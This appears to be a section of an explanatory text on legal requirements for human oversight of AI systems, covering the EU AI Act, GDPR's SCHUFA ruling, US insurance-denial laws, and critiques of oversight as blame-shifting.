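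## Legal duties and blame for the person who signs off

If the shop's developer approves the command that deletes customers' accounts, the log will show her name next to the approval. Her employer chose to have her approve commands, but in medicine, lending, policing and some other fields the law requires a person to oversee an AI system or make the final decision. Critics argue that some of these laws mainly ensure there is somebody to blame.

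### The EU AI Act

Most duties in the EU's AI Act concern "high-risk" systems. These include systems for hiring, credit scoring, education and law enforcement, along with AI in products such as medical devices. The duties fall on the provider, which develops the system, and on the deployer, which uses it.

*Article 14* of the Act, reproduced in the European Commission's online guide, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them. The system must enable overseers to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The right-hand column applies them to a nurse who receives sepsis alerts.

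| What the overseer must be able to do | Sepsis example |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults | Know that the model misses one in five patients with sepsis, and notice if alerts suddenly stop |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Remember that she may accept a score without looking for evidence |
| Interpret the output correctly | Know whether a score of 60 means a 60% risk |
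| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Dismiss an alert, or call a doctor about a patient with a low score |
| Intervene, or stop the system safely | Switch the alerts off |

The Act mentions automation bias by name, particularly for systems that give information or recommendations to human decision-makers. But it only requires that overseers be able to stay aware of this bias, which may not help them resist it. In Qazi and colleagues' first trial, doctors with 20 hours of AI training still did much worse when half the advice was wrong.

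Article 14 also doesn't specify what share of errors overseers must catch. If a provider supplied clear instructions, a warning about automation bias and a working stop button, nurses might still miss most of the wrong scores, and it is uncertain whether that would count as effective oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests, from simple checklists to expensive experiments on how well oversight works. An experiment is needed to find out whether anyone presses the stop button in time, since a checklist can confirm only that the button exists.

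The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

Suppose the system wrongly matches 100 people, and a single reviewer would confirm 20 of these matches. Two reviewers whose mistakes are unrelated would both confirm only about 4. But if 15 of the 100 look so much like the wanted person that they fool everyone, a single reviewer would confirm those 15 and 5 of the other 85, while two reviewers would still both confirm about 15. The reviewers also have to work separately, because someone who sees a colleague's answer may just agree with it.

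The two-person check doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Police and border forces are among the most likely users, so this exception could cover much of the technology's use. Even so, police who use such a system on recorded footage must not base a decision with adverse legal effects solely on its output.

### What deployers must do, and when

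*Article 26*, in the same guide, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A nurse who has the training and authority to reject an alert but no time to examine the patient arguably lacks support.

Deployers must also monitor the system. If they have reason to think it presents a risk, they must stop using it and promptly tell the provider and the authorities. A bank that scores borrowers must tell them that it uses a high-risk system in decisions about them.

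Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months would be too short for breast screening, where the MASAI trial counted interval cancers for up to two years. A programme that deleted its logs sooner couldn't look up how the system had scored the cancers that screening missed.

Neither article puts a legal duty on the overseer, but her employer or professional regulator may still hold her responsible. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* predicts that how closely she followed instructions will matter if the system causes harm. The deployer also chooses who does the job. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, complains that nobody says who this person is.

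These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

| High-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under EU safety law, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
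| Systems already on the market before the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
| Systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

If a sepsis model reached the market in July 2028, a private hospital could use it for years without Article 14 applying to it. If retraining counts as a significant change in design, providers will have a reason not to retrain old models, even where doing so would make the models safer.

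The rules for medical AI could change again. The Commission can limit the Act's requirements, including Article 14, for AI in products where product law already gives equal or better protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify when those limits apply.

The amendment also weakened a general training duty that already applies. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. Now they only have to take measures to support that understanding, and they do not have to guarantee any individual's level of knowledge.

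### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which is already in force, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) treats this right as a ban in principle, so an organisation can be in breach even if nobody complains. An automated decision is allowed only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision. The rules are tighter for decisions that use health data.

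The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, makes it harder for a company to get around the word "solely" by having an employee approve whatever the software produces. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay loans and sells the scores to banks and other firms. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

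The court disagreed. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to make, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

The CJEU was concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain how it had reached the score, and the bank generally wouldn't have the information to explain it. The ruling didn't make credit scoring illegal, but left the German court to decide whether a national law authorised SCHUFA's scoring, which that court seriously doubted.

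The CJEU gave no figure for how much reliance is "strong". If a bank's decisions match the score 98% of the time, its loan officers may have read every file and found the score nearly always right, or they may have read none. Similarly, a 97% approval rate doesn't show whether developers read an agent's requests. The bank could check the applications where the score conflicts with the rest of the file. If its officers follow the score in nearly all of these too, the score in effect determines the decision. Even careful reading may not satisfy the CJEU, because the court considered how often a low score led to a refusal, not how long anyone spent on the file.

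A European hospital with a sepsis alert like TREWS would have a stronger argument that its staff make the decisions, because clinicians rejected 62% of the TREWS alerts they evaluated.

### A doctor for every denial

Some US states require a clinician's judgement only when an insurer refuses to pay. The Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025), in effect since the end of June 2026, applies both to claims for care already given and to prior authorisation, in which a doctor asks the insurer to approve a treatment beforehand. Before the insurer can deny either as not medically necessary, its medical director must review the denial individually. The director must use independent medical judgement and "may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source".

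The statute doesn't mention AI, so it applies equally to a recommendation from software, a nurse or an outside contractor. It also sets no minimum time for a review, so a director could claim to have reviewed 1,000 denials whether they spent ten minutes on each (about 167 hours in total) or ten seconds (less than three hours).

Washington State's 2026 law on prior authorization mentions AI. The Washington Senate Democrats' *Orwall bill to improve prior authorization transparency signed into law* (2026) explains that software may approve requests under certain conditions, but a licensed provider must review a request before the insurer can deny care as medically unnecessary. The Washington State Legislature wrote in *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (2026) that it isn't always clear who makes these decisions or how.

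In both states, the proposed outcome determines whether a case needs a clinician. A deferral rule would instead send the clinician the cases the software is most likely to get wrong, including some it would approve. The states' approach makes sense if the aim is to protect patients, because a mistaken denial can leave a patient without treatment, while a mistaken approval mostly costs the insurer money. Insurers may also approve some borderline requests to avoid paying for a review.

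### Green's objection

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 policies on how public bodies should use algorithms. Some restricted decisions made without human involvement, some stressed that officials must be free to depart from an algorithm's advice, and some required that officials' involvement be meaningful.

Green argues that people have not been shown to be capable of the oversight these policies require. Research has found that people often follow an algorithm when it is wrong, override it when it is right, and can't judge how good it is. If so, human oversight doesn't work as a safeguard, but a government can still point to it when adopting a flawed or controversial system, and frontline staff then take the blame for the system's mistakes. On this view, requiring human oversight can be worse than not requiring it, because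 the requirement makes a system look acceptable when a government might otherwise have rejected it.

He proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all for the decision in question and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public could then review this justification, and the agency would need democratic approval to go ahead.

The experiments and hospital records described earlier support part of Green's argument. Anthropic's paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, but clinicians using TREWS could tell correct alerts from false ones to some extent. People's ability to oversee a system varies so much between tasks that a legislature can't assume they have it. This supports Green's demand for evidence rather than a general belief that oversight works or fails.

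To collect the evidence, an agency could plant wrong outputs among its normal cases, with safeguards so that nobody acts on them, and record how many of them staff catch. If staff caught 30 of 50, the true rate could be from about 46% to 74%. Catching 120 of 200 would narrow the range to about 53% to 67%. The agency would also have to measure how often staff reject correct outputs. A small town might find such a test too expensive, but several towns with the same software could share one if their staff worked under similar conditions.

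The agency also needs to know how well its staff performed without the algorithm. An algorithm with weak oversight might still make fewer mistakes than officials working alone, and refusing to use it would then leave people worse off.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that a human operator can play a similar role in an automated system. When something goes wrong, the operator takes the blame despite having had little control over what happened, and this protects the system and the organisations behind it.

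One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water escaped, but a light on the control panel led operators to believe the valve had closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Much of the blame still fell on the operators.

Sign-off records can turn the person who signs into a crumple zone, who absorbs blame for failures that others helped cause. Suppose a nurse receives 24 false sepsis alerts for each correct one. One night she dismisses a correct alert, and the patient dies. The software has stored her name, the time and her click, so an investigator who starts from the log will find her first. The log has no comparable entry for the manager who set the alert threshold so low, or for the decision to leave the ward short of staff.

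Operators are sometimes at fault. Prosecutors in Arizona charged the operator in the Tempe crash, who had been watching a television show, but did not charge Uber. Elish's concept doesn't excuse such behaviour, but it is a reason to ask whether operators had the information, time and authority to act differently, and who decided how much of each they had. A hospital could make these questions easier to answer by recording the alert threshold, the number of alerts that shift and the staffing level next to each sign-off.

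### Reasons other than catching errors

A legislature may have good reasons to require a human decision even if people are poor at catching errors. *Better together* (Corrêa, 2025) separates the claim that oversight reduces bias and error from the claim that it makes a person accountable. Defenders of human decisions also argue that a person can use information the system lacks, and that someone needs the authority to stop the system. Each of these purposes needs its own evidence.

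| Purpose | Evidence that the arrangement achieves it |
|---|---|
| Catch the system's errors | The share of wrong outputs that staff correct, and of right ones that they spoil |
| Let people appeal to someone | The share of wrong decisions that people get reversed, and how long this takes |
| Use information the system lacks | Better decisions when staff have that information than when they don't |
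| Stop a faulty system | The time from the first sign of a fault until someone stops the system |

A named decision-maker gives a patient someone who must answer her objections. But ResourcePro's *Arizona Clarifies 2025 Health Insurance Denial Rules* reports that medical directors in Arizona no longer have to sign denials of prior authorisation, though insurers must keep an internal record of who was responsible. Denials must still give specific reasons, which a patient probably needs more than a signature. A name alone wouldn't have helped the woman in the SCHUFA case, because the bank couldn't have explained the score to her.

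A high success rate on appeal can also be misleading, because most wrong denials may never be appealed. Suppose an insurer denies 1,000 requests for treatment, 20 patients appeal and 16 win. If an independent doctor checked a random sample of the other 980 denials and found that one in ten was wrong, about 98 more patients would have been wrongly refused treatment. Appeals would then have corrected only 16 of about 114 wrong denials, or 14%.

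The argument from missing information is closest to error detection, because better information should lead to more accurate decisions. The triage nurse in the earlier example could see that the man was alert and chatting, information the model did not have. An insurer's medical director who reads the same electronic record as the software has no such advantage unless he also talks to the patient's doctor. An insurer could test whether talking to the doctor helps by randomly assigning cases to be reviewed with or without such a call, then having independent doctors judge the decisions.

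A manager with the authority to stop a system could watch how often staff and system disagree, the warning sign described earlier, so she doesn't need to be good at spotting single errors. She would also need to know that stopping the system wouldn't damage her career. If nobody has ever switched a system off, it may have worked perfectly, or staff may have been afraid to stop it. A hospital can find out by running a drill in which it feeds the system faulty data for invented patients and times how long somebody takes to turn it off.
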